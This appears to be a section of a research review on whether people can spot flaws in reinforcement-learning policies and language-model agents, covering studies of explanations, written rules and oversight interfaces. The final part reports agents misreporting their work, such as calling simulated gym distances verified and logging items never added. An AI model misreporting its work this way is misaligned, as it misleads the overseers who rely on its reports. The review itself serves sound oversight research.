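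In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, the researchers planted a change in the agent's surroundings. A simulated robot had learned fictional coffee recipes, with ingredients such as lava, in a kitchen that never changed during training. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the robot failed. Seventy people recruited online watched four such failures and tried to identify what had changed. For each failure, they chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

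The control group saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. The other group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing a situation in which the robot would have taken the correct action. The paper reports that these images significantly improved understanding, raised satisfaction and trust, and reduced mental effort. Including a control group that received no explanation is a strength of the design. However, the task resembled a spot-the-difference puzzle, since a table missing from the snapshot might appear in the image next to it. It's also odd to count higher trust as a success when the robot had failed in all four scenarios.

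### Crashes that nobody planted

Gajcin and Dusparic trained a highway driving policy in the usual way, without planting a flaw, and it crashed in 247 of 1,000 test drives. Their program, ACTER, takes the five actions before a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. The search favors sequences that change few actions, make those changes close to the crash, and would still work if the other cars behaved differently.

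Sixty people recruited through Prolific saw ten crashes with explanations. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how to prevent the crash. The researchers dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

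| Result | Full explanation | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

These percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 in the first row, and 46 and 50 in the second. The first result is not very surprising, because both groups had learned in training which actions mattered. The second is more informative, because only one group had seen ten examples of how to avoid a crash, and it was no better at avoiding new ones.

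If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in corrections would run from about 8 points worse to 5 points better with the full explanation. The true interval is somewhat wider because each person gave nine answers. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a gain as large as the one Olson and colleagues found is very unlikely for this task. Everyone had seen some explanations before taking the test, so the results don't show that the explanations were useless.

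People who had received the full explanations were more confident that they understood the policy, and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic see this as a warning of false confidence and point to a similar finding by Celar and Byrne (2023) about other kinds of AI decisions. Gajcin and Dusparic's evidence for the rise in confidence is weaker than their evidence for the lack of improvement. They ran eight one-sided tests on the ratings, and none of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

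### Why counterfactuals helped in one study and not in the other

Gajcin and Dusparic suspect their task was too complex. Earlier studies of counterfactual states, including Olson's, showed people one situation and one explanation at a time. Participants in the highway study had to follow several of the car's actions, the surrounding traffic and how each change affected what came next.

The questions also differed in difficulty, since choosing the worse of two agents is easier than finding the cause of a crash and a way to prevent it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of Olson's participants also named the blind spot. They had only four objects to choose from, and all ten explained situations from the flawed agent involved the same defect, so a person who misread a few could still get the right answer from the chart. In the highway task, each crash could have a different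 cause, so understanding one didn't necessarily help with the next.

Another difference seems at least as important. Olson and colleagues explained the same agents and games that participants were judging. Gajcin and Dusparic removed the explanations before the test, so their participants had to draw general knowledge about driving from ten examples. The coffee study partly supports this reading. Its participants also had to find the cause of a failure in a task with many steps, but they could see the explanation as they did so, and the paper reports an improvement. But that study compared explanations with no explanation, which makes an improvement easier to show.

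Olson's result is more relevant to an engineer who can generate an explanation for every case she examines. If she instead studies a few explained failures and then has to predict where the policy will fail next, her situation is closer to that of the highway participants.

### A planted flaw gives an upper bound

Most of these experiments made detection easier than it would be in an ordinary inspection. Olson's participants knew that one agent was defective and had four possible defects to choose from. ASQ-IT's participants knew what the car did wrong and only had to find out when. The blind spot in Space Invaders was large and present in every frame. Participants would presumably do worse with the same tools if they didn't know there was a flaw, or if it appeared in only one situation in a thousand.

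Even a result of 90% is less reassuring when an assessor has to judge one policy at a time. In signal detection theory, someone who picks the faulty member of a pair with probability P has a sensitivity of

d′ = √2 × z(P)

For P = 90%, that gives a d′ of about 1.81. With a neutral threshold, an assessor with this sensitivity would catch about 82% of faulty policies and reject about 18% of sound ones, so most of her rejections would be wrong if faulty policies were rare. The conversion assumes that she judges a single policy as skilfully as a pair. Olson's 30 participants also all judged the same pair, so the estimate applies at best to flaws like the one in that pair. No participant in these experiments compared two sound agents, so the results can't show how often someone who expects a defect would find one that isn't there.

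The bound also applies only to the people tested and the time they had. An engineer who had several days and could run her own tests might find flaws that a student misses in half an hour. Amitai and colleagues chose graduate students for their debugging task because crowd workers have an incentive to finish quickly.

Poor results under such favourable conditions are therefore more informative than good ones. Twelve of the 30 people given Olson's better explanations failed to name the ship as what the agent couldn't see, although they knew it was one of four things and had ten situations to work out which. There is little reason to expect them to find a smaller flaw that nobody has told them about.

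## Experiments on predicting, comparing and approving policies

Most participants in the flaw-finding experiments knew that something was wrong with the agent, but an engineer who receives a new policy usually doesn't know whether it has a flaw. She has to work out what goal the policy has learned, how it will behave in new conditions, whether it is better than the last version and whether to use it. Researchers have tested people on each of these questions, mostly with simple games and participants recruited online.

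### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific for their Ms. Pac-Man study. They had trained one agent for each of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and the ghosts that become edible afterwards, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each question showed participants a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions with each of four types of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer.

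| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident or very confident answers (of 400) | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

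The average participant got 34.9% right, or between five and six answers out of 16. The best got nine and the worst got one.

The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing. The sentence and the saliency map explain only the next action, and many actions fit several goals. An agent that turns left may be chasing a ghost, fleeing one or heading for a dot. The reward chart worked well for only one agent, the one trained to lose lives, because only that agent had negative expected rewards. On the other three goals, people who saw the chart did little better than chance.

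The agent trained to lose lives is the closest thing in the study to a dangerous policy. Even with the video clips, people identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers. In 28 answers they thought it was hunting pills and ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. With saliency maps, people most often answered that the agent was eating dots.

Participants were also overconfident. They felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were correct, compared with 29% of the answers they felt unsure about. They rated their understanding of the next-action sentences almost as highly as their understanding of the clips (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), although they answered correctly only about half as often with the sentences. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and the researchers included no attention checks after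 the start, so a better survey might have produced higher scores. But confusion doesn't explain the overconfidence, since confused people ought to report that they are unsure.

### Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions

Safety often depends on how a policy behaves in conditions where people haven't watched it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict such behaviour, using an agent in a small grid of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched ten clips of the agent. They then saw it start in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed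 a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

One group saw ten random clips from the familiar room, and another saw clips containing critical states. The third group saw clips in which a separate program steered the agent to a random reachable place in the grid, then handed control back to the policy. These clips, which Frost and colleagues call *counterfactual trajectories*, show what the agent would do in places it doesn't normally go.

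Participants, ten in each group, chose the right video 4% of the time after seeing random clips, 15% after critical states and 36% after counterfactual trajectories. Guessing would give 33%, so the clips must have misled the first two groups, neither of which had seen the agent in the unfamiliar room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which would lead them to pick the video of the successful policy.

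The counterfactual trajectories removed this false impression, but the people who saw them learned little. Even after several examples of the agent in the unfamiliar conditions, they did no better than guessing.

In another task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point. The three groups were right in 63%, 64% and 69% of cases, with no significant difference between them. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The participants had little time and probably no experience of reinforcement learning, and Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers instead. Still, a developer would normally show a customer ten successful runs.

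People might do better if someone taught them the policy. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a method from mathematics lessons in which pupils explain and correct a wrong solution. Thirty-nine people learned the trade-offs two simulated robots make, such as whether a taxi will drive through mud to save a few steps. They watched demonstrations and then took practice tests, in which one group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its prediction, and a third explained and corrected a wrong path. All 39 took a test straight afterwards, and 30 took another a day or so later.

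The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, retention, perceived understanding or effort. Between the two tests, the average number of correct answers rose in the groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention. But a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59), and only eight to twelve people per group took the later test. The study was also too small to show that the method doesn't work.

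Of the 25 people who had to give written reasons, 15 mostly reasoned about what the robot gains and loses, for example that a detour to a recharging station would use more energy than it gave back. These 15 generally predicted the robot's path better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task, though those groups had only one to four members each.

Working out a policy's goal and what would achieve it is a good way to predict a competent policy, and both of Narayan's robots behaved optimally. The wrong paths in the lessons were mistakes that earlier participants had made about the robots. But the same reasoning would miss a rare flaw in a policy. Someone who correctly infers that the car is trying to reach the goal without hitting the wall will predict that it brakes in the bad corner, where it actually keeps its speed.

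Her prediction score would barely drop. If the bad corner accounts for one in 1,000 states the car meets, a test with 20 randomly chosen states would have a 2% chance of including it. To learn anything about safety from a prediction task, researchers have to include states in which the policy fails, as Frost and colleagues did.

### Choosing between agents

Understanding an agent's strategy doesn't necessarily help people choose the right agent for a job. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested both abilities with three Pac-Man agents. One pursued the high scores for eating blue ghosts, one pursued only power pills, and one was rewarded for every step it stayed alive. The study compared a new way of generating counterfactual states with the method Olson and colleagues had used to expose the blind agent in Space Invaders. A control group saw the original game images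 without counterfactuals.

For each agent, participants saw five situations selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS and named the objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. The control group averaged 0.8 out of three points, the group with Olson's method 1.18 and the group with the new method 1.65. Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. The counterfactual states gave no significant advantage in this task.

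Huber and colleagues think that participants didn't know the game well enough to judge which strategy suited which goal. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Someone who correctly reports that a policy avoids ghosts may still recommend it for the wrong goal. If lack of game knowledge was the problem, domain experts should do better, although the study didn't test any.

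The gain in understanding is somewhat uncertain too. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the group with the new method, but nobody in the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual state. This could apply only to people who had been offered them, so those who remained in that group may have been more diligent. The generated images were also often wrong. For the Pac-Man agents, only 46% to 59% of the new method's images made the agent take the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for Olson's method. For the two Space Invaders agents from Olson's study, the rates with Olson's method were 17% and 18%. People had still used such images to find the blind spot, probably because the ship never moved in them.

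In practice, people often choose between a policy and its updated version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who gave feedback to an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. Five times, participants marked moves they would have made differently, and the software switched to the pre-trained policy that best matched their corrections. One group was only notified of each update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers varied the board on which the two policies played.

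In the group that only received notices, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the participant had given feedback, and 65% improved its average over 18 boards. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average. When the update lowered the average, people who watched the policies on the feedback board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, although the researchers had told them that updates can do harm. People who watched on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a *salient-contrast* demonstration, chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

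This is strong evidence that the choice of demonstration matters. Replaying the case that someone complained about, which is the usual choice, was a poor way to judge the update as a whole. But the software had to score both policies with the correct reward function to find the board with the greatest contrast. A developer who has that function can compare the policies' average scores directly, without a person watching. A person is most useful when the reward function is incomplete, and a demonstration chosen with an incomplete function may not show what the function leaves out.

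In this study, the better policy could be the less safe one. A blue ball added 4 points and a step into lava subtracted 3, so a policy that crossed a lava tile to fetch a blue ball could score higher than one that left the ball alone. A cautious participant who rejected the lava-crossing policy would have been marked wrong.

### Critical states and the decision to deploy

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked more directly whether people would deploy a policy. They proposed showing users a policy's critical states and gave two ways to find them. One is to look for low entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. If it almost always brakes in a given state, the entropy there is close to zero. The other uses Q-values and calls a state critical if

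max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose. For the car near the wall, with Q-values of −80, 10 and 60, the difference is about 63. On the open road, with 55, 58 and 60, it is about 2.

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest, while Huang's rule subtracts the average. Suppose a car has nine possible actions, eight worth 60 and one worth −80. HIGHLIGHTS scores this state 140, because one action would be disastrous. Huang's rule scores it about 16, because a random action would usually be fine. If only one action is worth 60 and the other eight are worth −80, HIGHLIGHTS still gives 140 and Huang's rule gives about 124. Huang's rule therefore picks out states where few actions have high Q-values.

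Both rules miss states whose danger the network hasn't learned, but Huang and colleagues hoped users could learn from these omissions. If a self-driving car's critical states include no red lights, a user who notices can decline to ride in the car.

They used the game Pong to test whether 72 Mechanical Turk participants would notice such gaps. The researchers assembled sets of critical states, each with at most one error, instead of using a trained policy. When a set showed the paddle making a wrong move, people trusted the policy significantly less and were less willing to deploy it. When a set left out an important situation, neither rating fell significantly. People who saw these incomplete sets were slightly more inclined to take control of the paddle in the game's decisive moments, but this could have been chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed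 a moderate effect. Still, people reacted far more strongly to a visible mistake than to a missing situation, and a flaw that the network doesn't recognise would appear as a missing situation.

For the main study, the researchers trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed only slightly more often, once every 640 time steps, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies in one of three ways: in ten critical states per policy, in randomly chosen states, or in a one-minute drive.

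People who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, including on whether they would deploy it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also looked at particular traffic scenes and said how likely they would be to take control. Those who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no such difference. The test adjusted for each person's general readiness to intervene but otherwise treated their 14 answers as independent, so the p-value is probably too small. The study therefore supports the paper's claim about taking control better than its claim that people make more informed decisions about deployment.

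Showing people critical states also made them less likely to take control of either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but intervening less is good only in scenes the policy can handle and is dangerous in the rest. The statistical tests combined seven scenes, including at least two that the weaker policy was known to fail, so they don't show whether people took control where they needed to.

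The better policy still crashed once every 700 steps. Some of those crashes were unavoidable, since the car could steer but not brake. A real certifier would ask whether the better policy is good enough, and comparing the policies doesn't show that. The study set no acceptable crash rate, so the question about deployment had no correct answer.

More recent work often has the same gap. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people in a university lobby watched a robot arm repeatedly try to put a can on a shelf, sometimes dropping it or pushing it into the shelf. They then rated how useful different kinds of information would be for deciding whether to use such a robot. Participants in an online version generally rated every kind as useful, so it is hard to tell from the ratings which kind would improve their decisions. *ReShap* (2026),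 which presents a method for making policies easier to interpret, includes a "trust calibration" task in which people watch pairs of clips and rate how much they trust each agent. To show that participants' trust is calibrated, the researchers would also need to compare the ratings with how well the agents perform.

Solomon and colleagues came closer to a real approval decision by making participants' bonuses depend on it. After the five updates, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, and the score affected their bonus. In the group that had seen salient-contrast demonstrations, participants who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who chose to play themselves. The other groups showed no such pattern. This suggests that people who had seen informative comparisons could also judge, to some extent, whether their agent was worth using. However,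 the paper doesn't compare each agent's score with what its user would have scored, so some participants who chose the agent might have scored higher by playing themselves.

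## Experiments in which people check written rules

Even the best-chosen clips show a policy's behaviour in only some of the states it may meet. Some researchers prefer to give assessors a policy they can read, written as a decision tree, a short program or a set of logical rules.

### The case for rules

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained such trees directly by reinforcement learning. One tree lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg isn't touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero, the tree sets the main engine's output to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. Every state leads down exactly one branch, so the tree gives the policy's action in every state.

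Paleja and colleagues argue that an explanation of a neural network may be wrong, or may be accurate only for cases close to the one it explains, whereas a decision tree is the policy itself. An engineer can look for anomalies in the tree, check edge cases and change a threshold. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) makes a similar case for policies written as programs, because a user can step through a few conditions to find the branch behind a decision. Computers can also check trees faster than networks. Doubling the size of a tree roughly doubles the work of verifying how it responds to small changes in the input, although this verification covers only single decisions, not whole drives.

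These advantages apply in full only if the tree is small and is the policy that will run. Many trees are copies of a trained network. In *ReShap*, one such copy chose the same action as the original network in 78% of states of a lunar-landing task but earned only 46% of its reward. An engineer who approved that tree would have learned little about the network. Ringer and Tokio (2026) report in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. The trees printed in *ReShap* are readable because the researchers cut them to three levels, but the performance figures are for the full trees. Paleja and colleagues accept that harder tasks may need bigger trees, which experts could still read in parts. The expert would then have to choose which parts to read, much as a viewer has to choose which clips to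 watch.

Few advocates of rules have tested them on people. *Scheduling That Speaks* leaves such studies to future work. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that surveys call for user studies to verify every belief about interpretability. Because user studies are expensive, it proposes measuring a policy's running time and memory use instead. Those measurements can't show whether a reader would notice a dangerous branch.

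### Judging specifications for capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors, so they ran an experiment. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that a system has to meet over stretches of time. Its operator G means that a condition holds throughout an interval, and F means that it holds at least once. Here is an invented example for an agent that has to fetch a flag and bring it home:

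G[0,30](distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home)

The specification requires the agent to stay more than one space away from any red player for 30 steps, reach the flag at some point in the first 20, and be at home at some point in the 30. These conditions don't guarantee a win, though they appear to. If the agent starts at home, it meets the last condition before it moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there, obeying the specification without winning.

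The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT, open to the general public, and from research groups in formal methods, the study of mathematical ways to specify and prove what a system does. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case consisted of a starting position in capture the flag and a specification that limited the blue team's plans. Blue had to bring the flag home and avoid the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or it allows plans that lose. They first practised with feedback, and they earned five dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

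On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 questions right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The spread suggests that some people were much better at the task than others, because if everyone had had a 45% chance on every question, the standard deviation would have been only about nine points.

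Participants leaned towards approval. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, but significantly more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Such an assessor raises few false alarms but misses many faults, and a missed fault is the more dangerous error when a specification is supposed to prevent accidents. The scoring overstates the problem somewhat, because people who rejected a losing specification for the wrong reason got no credit. The study may also understate it, because half the cases were invalid and people may miss more faults when faults are rare, as they do in visual search.

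Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented example, a plan that fetches the flag and returns home is easy to imagine and satisfies all three conditions. Noticing the plan that never returns home takes a separate effort.

The researchers presented the specifications as raw formulas, as English text with one condition per line, or as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. The length and nesting of a specification had no significant effect either. However, people did slightly worse on the more complex specifications, and even the longest had only 49 symbols.

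Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar varied widely in accuracy. They were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though 13 people are too few to rule out a small difference. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help in deciding which of their judgements to trust. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand, and think that training in auditing, where people look for ways to break rules, might help more.

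### Working out a tree's next move

Paleja and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about rules. They gave 34 people three forms of driving policy: a tree, a paragraph listing the tree's rules, and a neural network. For each form, participants calculated the car's acceleration and lane change from three sets of inputs, such as speeds and distances. They got more of these outputs right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05), and they were faster with both the tree and the paragraph (p < 0.001). They also rated both as more interpretable than the network. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures, and a picture of the traffic scene didn't help.

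The network was a weak baseline because participants had to calculate its output by hand, and no engineer would inspect a network that way. Comparing the tree with videos or maps would be more useful to someone choosing an inspection tool. Paleja and colleagues describe the tree as "quicker to validate", but they measured how long people took to calculate an output.

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) of Georgia Tech examined which way of writing the rules suits which reader. They recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them short clips of a simulated car on a highway. Participants answered four questions by choosing the car's next actions from five options, then answered the same questions again with the car's rules in front of them. The rules appeared as a tree, plain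 text, simplified text with indentation, or program code. All four versions gave the same rules, which came from a three-level tree that a person had originally specified.

People given the tree answered an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more questions correctly than people given either kind of text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the code.

The less computer science experience participants reported, the better they did with the simplified text relative to the tree and the code. More experienced participants also rated text less favorably relative to code. One participant called the code "functionally useless" for the task. The evidence about experience is limited because only 46 participants reported any, and they rated it themselves. Whether participants described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

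Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied participants' first impression of the car. Some participants first watched a video of the car crashing, and others watched it reach a finish line, although the same policy drove the car in both videos. Seeing the crash gave people a less favourable attitude to the system but did not affect how well they used the rules to predict the car's actions.

### One branch or every outcome

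The driving studies and the capture-the-flag study set different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A reader can calculate the output of a three-level tree by making three comparisons and following one of up to eight paths, without knowing what the numbers mean. In *ReShap*, 50 people traced decisions through a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, using tests such as whether feature 13 was at most 0.81. *ReShap* acknowledges that these numbered features have no explicit meaning, so a participant could name the correct action without knowing whether it led towards a ghost.

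To judge from written rules whether a policy is safe, a reader would have to consider every branch, the states that lead to it and what happens after the action. The rules give only the action, and its consequences depend on the road and the other drivers. For example, a rule to brake only when the car ahead is less than ten metres away specifies what to do in every state, but at motorway speed the car would brake too late. The reader also cannot check every route one by one, because an agent that can move in four directions has about 10^18 possible routes of 30 steps. The reader needs either an argument that rules out bad outcomes for whole groups of routes, or a single route that ends badly, which would show that the policy is unsafe.

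The difference between the tasks could also explain why format mattered in one study but not the other. A tree's layout leads the reader to the branch that applies, which is all she needs to make a prediction, but it helps her much less in thinking of a losing plan.

Siu and colleagues found some support for this distinction when they reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, but they also had more relevant training and only two answers to choose from. One of the three groups did not give significantly more right answers than wrong ones when the run broke the formula.

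People may judge trees more accurately than they judged Siu's specifications, because a tree fixes the action in each state, while a specification permits many plans. Paleja and colleagues had suitable policies for a test. In ten simulated drives on a model of a Michigan highway, a tree with four final branches and one input in each branch's steering and acceleration formulas made 30 unsafe lane changes, while a tree of the same shape with two inputs in each formula made none. Researchers could show people both trees and ask which one is safer, but Paleja and colleagues only asked participants in their user study for outputs.

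*STL* (Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Siu's experiment, tested a way to teach people the harder task. All participants judged specifications for a game in which an agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. One group built their own routes that satisfied a specification, to see whether any of them lost the game. A second group did the same and received feedback, and a third did not do the exercise. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. Accuracy was higher than in the first study, but this is not clear evidence of improvement, because guessing would have given 50% if participants chose only between valid and invalid. The exercise may have failed because participants still had to think of a losing route themselves, although software could check whether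 a route met the specification.

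## Studies of people checking the work of language-model agents

A *language-model agent*, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can type any text into any page, so nobody can write out its policy as a finite set of rules for an assessor to read, like those in a decision tree. The person who asked for the work usually judges one finished run from a long trace of text and screenshots. She rarely has a simulator to repeat the run a thousand times, or an obvious event such as a crash to count. If the agent reports how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, for example, she has to find out where it got the prices.

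The trace of an agent's run often contains the evidence a person needs to spot a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that went wrong and found that in 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In one run, an agent assigned to check results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

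People checking an agent's work have to find the errors among many sound steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divided agents' traces into short stretches and marked the faulty ones, which made up 17.4% of the stretches in failed runs and 6.3% in successful runs. Someone reading a failed run therefore reads almost five sound stretches for every faulty one. Because successful runs also contain errors, finding one doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong.

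### What people miss in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a system in which a language model operates a browser while the user can watch, edit its plan or take over. The system's trace shows screenshots alongside the planned steps, each action with a reason, and summaries of groups of actions.

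In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at the same time. Among attempts that didn't hit technical problems or run out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of 12 calculations of aquarium savings. These figures describe the person and the agent working together, so they aren't hit rates. The aquarium task gives something closer to a hit rate. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

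Participants could catch some errors only by comparing the text with the browser. In the wrong pizza order, the log listed three added items when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Other participants noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and trusted the answer anyway.

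Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had completed. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. The full trace was always available.

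| Display | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on correct results | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers decided only after the sessions which tasks should count that answer as correct.

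Participants who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done something similar. But a reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong number. Participants were least accurate on wrong results when they used the flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the process.

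### A controlled test of a better display

For the final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It kept the full trace, highlighted the relevant passages and linked each requirement and assumption to them. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted by the evidence. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

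Twelve other employees of a large technology firm each judged eight real runs of an agent based on GPT-5, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. The tasks were web research questions that no single screenshot could settle. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per run. They answered "yes" or "no" to whether each result was correct.

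They were right in 72.9% of cases (35 of 48 answers) with the ordinary display and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The effect size, Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), was 0.18. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table breaks down the answers using counts calculated from the published averages, with the ordinary display first in each pair.

| Result and answer | Answers | Average seconds | g for time | Average confidence (1–7) | g for confidence |
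|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, rejected | 13 / 13 | 271 / 230 | −0.65 | 3.54 / 4.23 | 0.37 |
| Wrong result, accepted | 11 / 11 | 252 / 234 | −0.20 | 3.64 / 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Correct result, accepted | 22 / 24 | 208 / 211 | 0.03 | 5.05 / 4.71 | −0.23 |
| Correct result, rejected | 2 / 0 | 151 / – | – | 1.50 / – | – |
| All | 48 / 48 | 233 / 221 | −0.29 | 4.17 / 4.60 | 0.56 |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong results (54%) with each display. With the new display, they gave two more right answers, both because they rejected fewer correct results. When they caught an error, they were also about 40 seconds faster with the new display.

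Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an accepted result was correct. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a result were surer on average when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a supervisor could have sent the hesitant approvals for a second check. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for correct results and 4.82 for wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible, because they were prominent and some were wrong.

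These results are uncertain because the study had so few participants. If the 24 answers per display were independent, the true hit rate with the new display could be up to 28 percentage points higher or lower than with the old one. The paper reports nine effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. Only the interval for the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong results excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88). The interval for the time saved on caught errors is −1.54 to 0.12.

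Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. Participants also tended to check the parts where an error would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

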